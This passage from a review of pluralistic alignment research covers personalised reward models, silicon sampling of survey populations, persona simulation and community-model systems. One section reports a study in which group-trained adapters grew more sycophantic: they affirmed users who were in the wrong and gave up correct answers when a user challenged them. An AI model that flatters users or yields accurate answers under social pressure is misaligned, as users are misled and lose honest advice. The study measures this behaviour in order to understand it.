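| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

The beliefs improve greatly, but the replies don't always express them. GPT-4o classified only 57 to 59 percent of this model's replies as containing the opinion the model had just selected, compared with 39 to 47 percent for DPO. The mix of opinions in the replies may therefore be quite different from the mix of markers. The method also needs data with explicit beliefs and, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, a separate model for each group.

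Matching a group's distribution is also a different goal from serving its members. Suppose 80 of 100 users want long replies and 20 want short ones. A system that chooses lengths at random in those proportions matches the population exactly, but it gives only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of users what they want. Always writing long replies would satisfy 80 percent. A system that recognises each user's preference would satisfy everyone, and it would work just as well if the split were 50 to 50, because it doesn't use the population's shares. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat personalisation as related to pluralistic alignment but distinct from it. In their view, a system can predict individuals accurately without covering a population, or match a population without giving a particular user a suitable reply.

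### Learning user types without labels

Demographic details are a weak guide to what a user wants, and users may prefer not to share them. Two methods from 2024 use a person's own comparisons as evidence instead.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, build on the ideal point model from psychology. Each reply is a point in a space, each person has an ideal point in the same space, and people tend to prefer whichever reply is closer to their ideal. PAL learns the space, along with a small number K of prototype points p_1 to p_K that all users share. Person i's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes:

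a_i = Σ_k w_ik · p_k

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. In a simplified case, the space is a single scale of reply length, with one prototype at 0 for brief replies and another at 10 for detailed ones. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal point of 3 and would choose a reply at 2 over one at 8. MaxMin-RLHF would have to place this user entirely in one group. For a new user, PAL keeps the space and the prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes far less data than training a new reward model. In a second version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so PAL can represent a user who wants detailed replies about medicine and brief ones about the weather.

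These weights describe the mixture of tastes within one person, not population shares. Averaging them over an app's users would describe only those users.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prototypes with a hidden variable z, a list of numbers that summarises a user. An encoder network takes a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z. A reward model then takes both a reply and a value of z, so the same reply can score differently for different users. Both networks are trained to predict each person's choices, with a penalty if the distribution over z strays too far from a fixed starting distribution. The language model can also take z as an input, so one set of weights can serve many users.

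The encoder outputs a distribution, so the system can measure its uncertainty about a user. Poddar and colleagues use this uncertainty to choose the most informative comparisons, which reduces the number of questions a new user has to answer. They also bound the scores, because comparisons don't fix a common scale across users, and users with larger scores could otherwise dominate training. On language tasks with conflicting preferences, their reward models outperformed earlier methods by 10 to 25 percent.

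Neither method shows what the inferred types represent. A prototype might correspond to an age group, a profession or a liking for bullet points, and a developer who sees only comparisons can't tell which. The data can also contain too little disagreement to learn from. Chen and colleagues found that current preference datasets, whose raters follow rigid rubrics, remove much of the difference between people.

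PRISM, a 2024 dataset from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, helps with both problems. It links feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries to their survey answers about their backgrounds and what they want from a language model. The participants held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. Many of the conversations were about controversial subjects on which people were likely to disagree. The samples from the United Kingdom and the United States are representative of those countries' populations, based on census data. Because each rating is linked to a participant's profile, researchers can check whether an inferred type matches a known group, or whether a reward model works worse for some groups than for others.

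### Side effects of training on a group's opinions

When a developer knows the groups, one adapter per group is a simple solution. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) examines what else such adapters change. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

They used OpinionQA to define 13 American groups by party, gender, education, income and marital status. Another model rewrote each survey question as a casual message from a user and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. In each training pair, the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply argued for a different one. Groups in the same category received equal numbers of pairs, from 13,500 for each gender to 28,170 for each party.

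Each group had one LoRA adapter trained by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies and another trained by DPO on the preference pairs. Repeating this for four base models, each with three to eight billion weights, produced 104 adapters. In a third condition, the model had no adapter but was told which group its user belonged to.

On 265 new questions, the base models favoured a group's most common answer about 40 percent of the time on average. The prompt raised this to 41 percent, supervised fine-tuning to 45 percent and the DPO adapters to 47 percent. The prompt result is weak evidence about personas in general, because the prompt described the user without asking the model to answer as a member of the group.

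Equal training helped some groups more than others. With DPO, the match rose from 40 to 53 percent for Democrats but only from 35 to 42 percent for Republicans, so the gap between them doubled. Women started slightly behind men but finished ahead, at 48 percent compared with 44. The results were too uncertain to rank the education groups or the income groups.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues then measured sycophancy in seven ways, using tests that did not state the user's group. In the social tests, the models replied to 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the community had decided that the poster was. Another model rated how warmly the reply affirmed the poster, how far it accepted the poster's account, and how much it hedged. In the factual tests, the user hinted at an answer, or responded to the model's answer with "I don't think that's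 right. Are you sure?"

The side effects differed by group. Compared with the base models, Republican DPO adapters affirmed the authors less in all four cases, and Democratic ones affirmed them more in three. When challenged, the Democratic adapters abandoned a correct answer on 10 percent of questions and the Republican adapters on 13 percent. Only three of the seven measures varied between groups by more than chance would explain: affirmation and the two measures of yielding to a challenge.

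A single sycophancy score would have hidden much of this, because an adapter often rose on one measure and fell on another. Nine of the 52 DPO adapters had an average change close to zero even though at least one measure shifted by more than a standard deviation.

Supervised fine-tuning made replies hedge less in all 52 cases, while adapters trained with DPO stayed closer to the base models on all three social measures. In three of the four base models, supervised fine-tuning also made adapters easier to mislead when a user gave a wrong hint or expressed doubt. The largest difference was in OLMo-3-7B, which lost 11.9 points of accuracy after supervised fine-tuning and 4.2 after DPO.

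Some of the social changes may not be sycophancy. One author had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital, then clashed with his supervisor over his lunch break. The Democratic adapter's reply defended him and blamed the employer, while the Republican adapter's reply upheld workplace rules. The most similar item in both sets of training data was a question about reducing work hours for family, and the two parties' most common answers to it were opposite. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the replies may reflect a moral view the adapters learned from the survey, though similarity doesn't prove that this item caused them. They also trained each adapter only once, so chance in training could explain some of the differences between groups.

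Another limitation is that the training pairs mark every answer except the group's most common one as wrong, even answers that large minorities of the group gave. Each adapter therefore learns to favour its own group's majority, much as a single reward model favours the majority of all users.

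## How have subgroups been used to simulate a population?

Silicon sampling estimates how a population would answer a survey by giving a language model short descriptions of real respondents and recording one answer for each. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it with GPT-3 on American politics. In later tests, such samples often came close to a population's average answer but misstated how people differ. Some researchers have responded by training models directly on survey results.

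### From backstories to a population estimate

The method starts with a survey of a representative sample, such as the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters. For each respondent, a program turns the recorded characteristics into a first-person backstory. One begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", which the model completes.

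The estimate follows the mixture formula, with a backstory b in place of a group:

P(v) = Σ_b P(b) · P(v | b)

The model supplies P(v | b), the probability of vote v given a backstory b, and the survey supplies P(b), the share of people with that backstory. Without the survey, the mix of people would come from the model's training text, and people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters. Suppose a model gives younger people a 20 percent chance of voting Republican and older people a 60 percent chance, and younger people wrote 80 percent of its training text. Its overall estimate of the Republican vote would be 28 percent. If half the electorate is young, silicon sampling would give 40 percent, because it would weight the two groups equally.

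This corrects the weights but not the model's beliefs about each group. If the 20 and 60 percent are wrong, the estimate will usually be wrong too. Argyle and colleagues call the accuracy that the method needs algorithmic fidelity: the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model match those in human groups. They propose four criteria for it:

- People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
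- People who read an answer can infer key parts of the backstory behind it (backward continuity).
- Answers follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
- Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data (pattern correspondence).

They set no numerical thresholds and instead ask for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups. Population estimates depend mostly on pattern correspondence. A model could write convincing answers for every backstory and still badly misestimate the share of people who hold each view.

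### What the GPT-3 studies found

The first study used a survey that had asked people for four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. GPT-3 wrote matching lists for the same respondents, for $29, and 2,873 people judged both sets. They took GPT-3's lists to be human about as often as the human lists (61.2 percent against 61.7 percent). They guessed the writer's party correctly for 52.8 percent of GPT-3's lists and 60.1 percent of the human ones, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing.

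The second study used GPT-3 to predict votes in three presidential elections. The backstories covered race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance and whether the person discussed politics. They also included state and feelings about the flag where the data were available. In the table, the first two columns of figures give the Republican share of the two-party vote, in percent. The other columns show how often the candidate GPT-3 rated more probable was the one the respondent reported voting for.

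| Election | GPT-3 share | ANES share | Match, everyone | Match, strong partisans | Match, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 85 | 97 | 59 |
| 2016 | 43.2 | 47.7 | 87 | 97 | 62 |
| 2020 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 89 | 97 | 53 |

The 2020 comparison is the hardest test because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. GPT-3 matched individuals at the highest rate that year but had its largest error in the overall share, six points. In 2012, it matched fewer individuals, but its errors largely cancelled out in the overall share.

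The backstories also stated each person's party and ideology, which makes most American votes easy to predict. GPT-3 predicted independents' votes in 2020 little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find this group especially hard to predict.

In the third study, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 ANES and predicted the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues measured the association between pairs of answers with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). On average, the GPT-3 values differed from the human ones by only −0.026, and pairs that were weakly associated in the human data were also weakly associated in GPT-3's. However, overestimates and underestimates offset each other in this average, so it can hide larger differences for individual pairs. Each prediction also relied on eleven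 real answers from the same person, which a researcher planning a new survey would not have.

Once a model has shown fidelity on a topic, Argyle and colleagues recommend using silicon samples to prepare studies with people, for example to test question wording or choose which relationships to study.

### Too little variation

In 2024, political scientists ran a harder test with ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI had trained as an assistant. They gave it the characteristics of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each person felt towards 16 social and political groups. They repeated this 30 times for each person.

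The average ratings were roughly right, but they varied too little, especially for feelings about racial and religious groups. ChatGPT also exaggerated hostility between political camps. The Democrats it simulated rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and some of these errors reached 10 to 20 points.

Both errors would mislead someone planning a study, because the number of respondents needed grows with the square of the ratio of the spread (standard deviation) to the effect size. In the human data, hostility between parties had grown by 7.8 points since 2012, with a spread of 31.4. In ChatGPT's data, it had grown by 12.5 points, with a spread of 16.1. A researcher relying on ChatGPT's data would recruit 33 people to be 99 percent sure of detecting the growth, but would need nearly ten times as many based on the human data.

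The team then used regressions, which estimate how strongly a characteristic such as age or income is associated with warmer feelings when the other characteristics are held constant. In 48 percent of cases, the estimate from ChatGPT's data differed significantly from the human one, and about a third of those estimates had the opposite sign. The estimates for ideology matched the human ones best, but a researcher using ChatGPT's data to study marital status or education could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

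The results were also unstable. After OpenAI updated the model, the same prompt produced less extreme ratings in July 2023 than it had in April. Researchers also have many choices to make, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how the answer scale is presented. It also checks whether such choices would change the conclusions of Argyle and colleagues' third study.

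One likely cause of the missing variation is the way assistants choose an answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for one answer at a time gave answer A in all 200 calls, but correctly put A at 70 percent and B at 30 percent when asked to describe the distribution. Silicon sampling usually takes one answer per call. If a model behaves this way, a group that splits 70 to 30 appears unanimous in the simulation, and adding more personas of the same kind doesn't restore the minority answer.

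### Machine bias

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) argued that models' errors are less regular than a constant lean, and called the pattern machine bias. A constant lean would be manageable, because if a model always overstated support for liberal positions by four points, a pollster could subtract four. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's design and reproduces its main results.

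Boelaert and colleagues used four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided respondents in five countries and three survey waves by sex, age, education, employment and marital status, merging rare profiles until every group had at least 20 people. This gave 687 groups for three of the questions and 639 for ideology. They gave each profile to a model as an interview-style prompt and used earth mover's distance to compare its answers with the group's.

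Most predictions were rated mediocre or worse. The models did worse than a simple statistical model based on the same demographic characteristics, and only slightly better than randomly shuffled survey answers. They also predicted very similar answers for different groups. On happiness, the median distance between two groups was 0.115 in the survey but only 0.033 for Mixtral-8x7B, an open model.

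This explains why a model is more accurate for different groups on different questions. If its answers put happiness at about 85 percent in every group, it will be accurate for a group where the true figure is 85 percent and far off for one where it is 60 percent. On religious attendance, the model again gives much the same answer for every group, but that answer may be closer to the second group's true figure. In Boelaert and colleagues' data, a group's distance from the model's average answer explained up to 95 percent of the variation in the model's error. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question, this distance contributed more to the error than demographic characteristics did.

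Machine bias is compatible with the liberal lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's feedback-trained models, because a model can lean one way overall and still favour different groups on particular topics. But machine bias makes any general correction unreliable, since a correction learned from questions about happiness may make answers about religion worse. In their reanalysis, da Silva and colleagues also found that when models do produce differences between groups, the differences are often between the wrong groups.

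### Success depends on the task

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes one application that worked well, a method that PyMC Labs developed with the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes a free-text reaction to a product idea rather than picking a number directly, and software converts the reaction into a rating by comparing its meaning with reference statements for each point on the scale. In 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by purchase intent with about 90 percent of the reliability that people show when they take a survey twice.

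Opinion surveys across countries are harder to simulate. In the same paper's test on the European Social Survey, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 when the prompt didn't name the country and 0.52 when it did. Naming the country clearly helps, but a correlation of 0.52 still leaves many countries in the wrong order, and results varied a lot between questions.

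*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a fast and a slow way of generating samples with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The fast one was cheaper and at least as faithful, but both samples still differed meaningfully from the human ones.

### Training on survey answers

Prompting relies on what a model has already learned about a group. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, instead trained models on groups' actual response distributions. Their dataset, SubPOP, pairs 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel with demographic and political subgroups, giving about 70,000 distributions, 6.5 times as many as earlier datasets. The test set has 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

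A single model with one LoRA adapter simulates every subgroup, and the prompt names the group. Training minimises KL(P‖Q), where P is the group's real distribution and Q is the model's prediction. This loss is especially high when the model gives very little probability to an answer that many people chose. If a group splits 70 to 30, a prediction of 99 to 1 has a loss of 0.78, compared with 0.08 for a prediction of 50 to 50. Training on the most common answer alone would favour the 99 to 1 prediction.

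Suh and colleagues tested the models on 22 American subgroups. None of the test questions appeared in the training data. This includes the questions from OpinionQA, because SubPOP leaves out the Pew surveys that OpinionQA uses. The table gives the average earth mover's distance from the human answers, so lower is better.

| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
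| Llama 2 (7 billion weights), best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights), trained on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion weights), best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion weights), trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A resample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

With prompting alone, the smaller model barely improved on equal probabilities. After training, it did better than a prompted model ten times its size. Across the four models tested, training reduced the distance by 32 to 42 percent compared with the best prompt for each. (The largest reduction given in the paper's summary is 46 percent.) Suh and colleagues report that the gains also extend to subgroups absent from the training data. This is an advantage over Group Preference Optimization, which needs some of a new group's answers before it can predict the rest.

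The remaining error is about three times what sampling real respondents would produce. Both surveys are American, so the results provide little evidence about other countries.

The comparison included Modular Pluralism, the system of community models. Its distance on OpinionQA was 0.285, worse than giving every answer equal probability. This shows that fine-tuning on a community's writing is a poor substitute for data on how its members answer. Separate components may still be a good idea, since nobody had trained these ones on survey distributions.

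Cao and colleagues (2025) took the same approach to countries. Suh and colleagues describe that work as using the World Values Survey to align a model's answers with those of entire national populations.

da Silva and colleagues compared several kinds of training on one small model with two billion weights. Training it to match response distributions preserved more of the differences between demographic groups than training it on a single target answer for each culture. A SubPOP-style version still had most trouble with putting the differences between the right groups. The versions differed in their training data and in how far that data overlapped with the test questions, so the comparison can't rank the methods.

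### Billions of personas

By August 2026, there were more personas available than people alive. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents 8.3 billion persona records for testing AI systems and other digital products on simulated users. Each record draws on a scheme of 1,290 characteristics, from age and region to hobbies and risk tolerance.

Most of these personas do not correspond to real survey respondents, so the system has to generate plausible combinations of characteristics. It draws one characteristic at a time, starting with basic ones such as age. For each later characteristic, it multiplies each value's share of the general population by an adjustment for the characteristics already drawn. It also rules out impossible combinations, such as a persona whose first language is English but who speaks no English. The system links two characteristics only where a source directly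 reports how they are related.

Li and colleagues also released a set of about one million records, choosing the synthetic ones so that the whole set would roughly match published figures for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. Matching the totals for each trait doesn't guarantee that the set has the right number of, say, older rural women, much less that it represents people's values accurately.

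GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the personas in 18,189 trials across eight tasks. Six of the tasks used about 1,000 personas per model. The table shows the percentage of simulated users who gave each response.

| Response | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitates to buy the board game Candy Land at a new price | 98.3 | 27.0 | 83.3 |
| Chooses a paid plan for the Notion app | 75.8 | 23.2 | 93.9 |
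| Is very likely to schedule an annual checkup in time | 50.5 | 41.4 | 29.7 |

A company relying on GPT 5.5 would worry about the price of the board game, and one relying on Opus 4.8 would not. The models might still agree about which users are most sensitive to price, even if they disagree about the overall level. To check this, Li and colleagues ranked the persona subgroups within each task and compared the rankings between models. Only 14 of 22 comparisons pointed in the same direction, when chance would give about 11. The median rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. In one task, all three models ordered four groups of users identically by how trusting they were. Trust was directly relevant to that task, which tested whether users would keep using a chatbot.

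Models can also get basic facts about a persona wrong. Personas run on GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 reported their own age band correctly about one time in six, no better than guessing, while those run on Haiku 4.5 were right every time. In a separate test of ten habits, such as using humour or commenting code, Opus 4.8 followed the persona in 366 of 400 trials, but following an instruction to be funny is a different skill from answering as a 60-year-old would.

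None of these checks compares the simulated users' choices with those of real people, so three models could agree on every ranking and all be wrong. Adding more personas reduces the random error in an estimate, but if a model overstates everyone's willingness to pay by five points, the estimate will still be five points too high. Li and colleagues advise checking important findings with more than one model and with human studies before applying them to real populations.

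### Predicting answers and deciding how to use them

A simulation succeeds if it predicts what people would say. If it correctly predicts that 54 percent of a city's residents support closing a street to cars and 46 percent oppose it, a pollster needs nothing more from it.

A system meant to represent the residents' values still has to decide how to respond when a resident asks whether the street should close. It could give the majority's view, set out both sides, or answer from the perspective of the person asking. Wu and Bodhwani accept that reducing disagreement to one answer can be useful when a system must choose an action, but the 54 percent figure isn't enough to tell whether this is such a case.

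In a simulation, the weights describe the population, so a survey or census can show that they are wrong. A system that represents values may have reasons to use different weights, for instance to give more weight to the people who live on the street. Designers can set these weights by hand or learn them from data, but an accurate forecast of the residents' answers doesn't justify either choice.

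## How can several community models work with one large model?

In one design, several community models comment on a question, and a large general model reads the comments before it answers. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) worked out this design for all three kinds of pluralism in *Modular Pluralism*. It builds on an earlier project that trained two community models to study American politics.

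### Two models of partisan Twitter

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) set out to probe a community's opinions without polling its members. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 4.7 million tweets by Democrats and another on the same number by Republicans. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. The tweets stop on 10 April 2020, the day an ANES survey of 3,080 adults began.

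The survey asked people to rate 30 public figures and groups from 0 to 100. For each one, both models completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times. A classifier marked each completion as positive, neutral or negative, and the average became the community's stance. The models' most probable next words also differed: after "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's was "hero" and the Republican model's was "liar".

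Averaged over five runs, the two models correctly identified which party had warmer feelings for 97.3 percent of the items. A keyword search, which averaged the sentiment of real tweets containing a person's surname, reached 93.3 percent. With 30 items, the difference is about one item. Answering "Democrats" every time would have scored 70 percent. The models' accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording, falling to 84.7 percent when the prompt was only the name.

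The search may have come so close because the models were also partly repeating existing tweets. Jiang and colleagues found that 65 percent of the Republican model's tweets and 70 percent of the Democratic model's were copied from the training data. Both methods also gave the politician Andrew Yang high ratings in both parties, probably because Twitter users don't represent the public well. The test only measured which party was warmer, so a model could pass it while badly misjudging how warm either party felt. Jiang and colleagues call their method "no substitute for deeper engagement with a community". *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes extending the method to states, metropolitan areas and congressional districts.

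### Six community models and three ways to use them

Feng and colleagues made six community models by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open assistant with seven billion weights, with LoRA. They trained one each on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and one each on social media posts with the same three leanings. Each community model reads the user's question and writes a comment, and a larger main model then produces the answer. The main model can be a closed commercial product, because the method needs only its text and its answer probabilities. To cover a neglected community, a developer can train one more small model and leave everything else unchanged.

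Suppose someone asks whether a city should close a street to cars, and three community models represent the surrounding neighbourhood, the suburbs and the rest of the city.

For Overton pluralism, the main model receives all three comments and summarises them. Its reply might say that closing the street would make the area quieter, that it would lengthen some people's drive to work, and that shop owners disagree about the effect on trade.

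For steerable pluralism, the request specifies a perspective, such as that of a suburban commuter. The main model picks the comment from the community models that best reflects this perspective, then answers the request using that comment and none of the others.

For distributional pluralism, the main model reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each answer. The system then averages these distributions. If the probabilities of "yes" are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, and the three areas have 30, 30 and 40 percent of the population, the result is

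0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.56

The main model, not the community models, produces these probabilities. If every comment is one-sided, the main model may become almost certain each time, and its probabilities would then no longer reflect the disagreement within each area. For example, with probabilities of 1, 0 and 1, the same weights would give 0.70.

Feng and colleagues suggest weighting groups by their share of the population, such as the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. But their experiments used equal weights by default, so the results mostly show the effect of averaging several comments, not of matching a population's true proportions.

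They estimate that six community models add about 10 percent to the computation of a main model with 405 billion weights. This estimate compares only the sizes of the models. In the distributional mode, the main model must also run once for each comment, which adds more computation.

### Results for the three aims

The experiments used six main models, each in a pretrained version and a version trained as an assistant. All date from 2024 or earlier, and "ChatGPT" refers to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the gains may not carry over to models from late 2026.

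To measure Overton coverage, Feng and colleagues took 3,132 situations from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists the values at stake in each. For example, free speech is one of the values listed for taking down the online forum 4chan. Another model judged whether any sentence of a response expressed each value. With the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 assistant, coverage rose from 17 percent without community models to 29 percent with them. The 70-billion version improved from 19 to 36 percent, but the 7-billion version fell from 17 to 15, perhaps because it was worse at summarising six comments. The percentages depend on the judge. With ChatGPT as the main model, coverage was 29 percent under one judging model and 55 percent under another.

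In one test of steerable pluralism, the task was to judge whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. ChatGPT was right 60 percent of the time alone and 73 percent with community models. In a second test, based on OpinionQA, the task was to pick a demographic group's most common answer. Community models raised accuracy from 53 to 56 percent overall, and from 46 to 54 percent for groups defined by political party. The larger gain for parties makes sense because the community models were trained on political news and forums.

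The distributional tests used two datasets. MoralChoice contains dilemmas with two possible actions. The target is 100 to 0 if the right action is clear and 50 to 50 if it is not, so the targets come from the dataset's design rather than a survey. On GlobalOpinionQA, Feng and colleagues report that the community models reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance by an average of 14.9 percent, with reductions of 25.8 percent for the United States and 9.3 percent for Nigeria. The table gives the distances without and with the community models.

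| Main model | US, without | US, with | Nigeria, without | Nigeria, with | All countries, without | All countries, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, pretrained | 0.283 | 0.217 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.329 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 13B, assistant | 0.294 | 0.228 | 0.324 | 0.311 | 0.322 | 0.286 |
| ChatGPT, pretrained | 0.329 | 0.237 | 0.322 | 0.266 | 0.360 | 0.274 |
| ChatGPT, assistant | 0.408 | 0.288 | 0.423 | 0.321 | 0.435 | 0.316 |

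The figures for the two countries compare the system with the main model alone. Measured that way, the average reduction for all countries would be about 20 percent. The 14.9 percent figure is closer to the reduction calculated from the distances when the system is compared with the best alternative method, such as prompting for diverse views. For Nigeria, the community models made the pretrained Llama 2 worse.

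The prompt named the country, but the community models were the same six, trained on mostly American and Western text. They don't correspond to groups within Nigeria or Japan, so the system was not combining the views of each country's own communities. Some of the gain may come from averaging, which makes an overconfident model less certain. On OpinionQA, the community models raised the entropy of ChatGPT's answers, a measure of their spread, from 0.40 to 0.71, but barely changed that of its pretrained version, from 1.07 to 1.06. The pretrained version's results on GlobalOpinionQA still improved, which suggests that averaging isn't the whole explanation.

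Feng and colleagues then trained a community model for each continent on descriptions of cultural norms. Adding the Asian model to the original six reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2 percent on average, and adding the African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7 percent. Results for other countries remained stable. But replacing all six political models with the continental ones did not help. With ChatGPT, the average distance for all countries was 0.316 with the political models, 0.322 with the continental ones and 0.300 with both sets.

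### How much of a comment reaches the answer

The summarising mode only works if the main model uses what the community models write. Feng and colleagues checked this with a model that classifies whether one text implies another. They counted a comment as reflected if it implied at least one sentence of the final answer. Even by this lenient standard, only 51.2 percent were reflected, or about three of the six comments. The share was higher for the social media models (57.7 percent) than for the news models (44.7 percent), so the social media communities had more influence although nobody had given them more weight.

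In the other direction, 33.8 percent of the sentences in the answers did not follow from any comment. Feng and colleagues regard these additions as useful, because the main model can supply views that the community models missed. On putting an injured animal out of its misery, for example, it added the reasonable view that people should not decide when an animal's life ends, which no community model had contributed. But about a third of the text therefore depends on which views the main model produces on its own, and one reason for adding the community models was to correct the main model's skew.

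### Does a community model represent its community?

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, objects that Modular Pluralism assumes each community model represents its population well, which he calls "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption". Feng and colleagues do not test this assumption. All their tasks score the combined system, and the faithfulness test only compares the answer with the community models' comments. A direct test would need to compare those comments with a survey of the people each model represents, such as those who write on centrist Reddit forums. Jiang and colleagues could check their models only because the ANES records respondents' party.

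The published examples count against this assumption. In the injured animal example, all six community models accepted that killing it could be the humane choice. In the 4chan example, several comments presented both sides, and one ended with "There is a valid debate here." All six models began as copies of the same assistant, and training each one on a single pass through a community's text may not have changed their opinions much. Suh and colleagues also found that Modular Pluralism predicted OpinionQA answers worse than equal probabilities did. This is further evidence against the assumption, although they too scored the combined system.

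Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, provide evidence on how much a model gains from one community's data. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities and trained models to distinguish comments that the community had strongly upvoted from those with ordinary or low scores. The best type of model ranked an upvoted comment above a low-scoring one 74 percent of the time when trained on that community alone, and 73 percent when trained on all 15 together. Prompted models, including GPT-4o, reached 62 percent at most. Training on real data was clearly better than describing the community in a prompt, but separate models added little. (Each separate model saw only about a fifteenth of the data, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.)

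A component can also match a community overall and still be wrong about particular questions. *Handle with CARE* (2026) compares simulated and real reactions in 207 Reddit communities. When the prompt described the community, the models' overall mix of tones and attitudes came closer to the real one, but the gains "largely collapse" for reactions to individual posts.

Jo avoids the assumption by training on survey distributions directly, as Suh and colleagues did. He trained a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights on some OpinionQA questions, then had it predict the answers to others. Training reduced the average earth mover's distance between its predictions and the human answers from 0.22 to 0.13. But adjusting the untrained model's temperature, a single setting that controls how certain it is, reduced the distance to 0.17. The tests of Modular Pluralism did not include a comparison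 with a temperature-adjusted model.

Community models need only text, not survey responses, so developers can build them for groups that nobody has surveyed. However, the models' accuracy is also hardest to judge for those groups.

### Five continents

In *Cultural Palette*, Yuan, Di and colleagues (2024) built a system with one community model for each of five continents. To make training data, they had GPT-4o answer 7,805 questions from PRISM from every continent's perspective. GPT-4o then revised the answers using Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which describe national cultures by traits such as individualism. The African model, for example, therefore learned from GPT-4o's portrayal of African values rather than from answers given by Africans.

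When a question names a country, all five continental models write drafts. A sixth model, made by merging the five, reads the drafts and produces the answer. To set the mix for each question, a gate compares the model's internal representation of the question with its representations of prompts about each continent, and converts the similarities into five proportions that sum to one. It then blends part of the continental models' parameters in those proportions. A question about Kenya should draw mainly on the African model.

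Yuan and colleagues tested Cultural Palette on GlobalOpinionQA for 18 countries, scoring similarity to the real answers out of 100. With Llama 3.1, the base model scored 63.8, Modular Pluralism 73.8 and Cultural Palette 75.9. With Qwen2.5, the scores were 61.2, 69.5 and 73.6. On Llama 3.1, removing the merged model lowered Cultural Palette's score to 70.6, and removing the drafts lowered it to 71.9.

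The systems differed more on a second measure, the correlation between predicted and real answers, which was 0.56 for Cultural Palette and −0.04 for Modular Pluralism. As with ada on OpinionQA, a system could score well on similarity without identifying which answers are popular.

The continents are also very broad groups. One model for the Americas covers both Bolivia and the United States, so any distinction between the two countries has to come from the base model and the prompt.

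### Health care, and components without a community

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested Modular Pluralism on health. Their benchmark has 13,601 situations, such as abstaining from vaccination, and 5,245 multiple-choice questions, selected from existing datasets including OpinionQA and Value Kaleidoscope. All eight assistants tested covered more values when prompted for diverse views than when used with Modular Pluralism, and seven of them also covered more values when used alone than with Modular Pluralism.

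Part of this gap comes from how it is measured. The judging model checks one sentence at a time, so longer answers have more chances to match a value. ChatGPT averaged 9.2 sentences when it answered alone and 5.2 when it summarised community comments.

Shetty and colleagues also found that the summarising step lost many values. The six comments together covered 48 percent of the listed values, but the final answers covered only 15 to 25 percent. In the distributional mode, which needs no summary, Modular Pluralism performed closer to the other methods and was sometimes the best.

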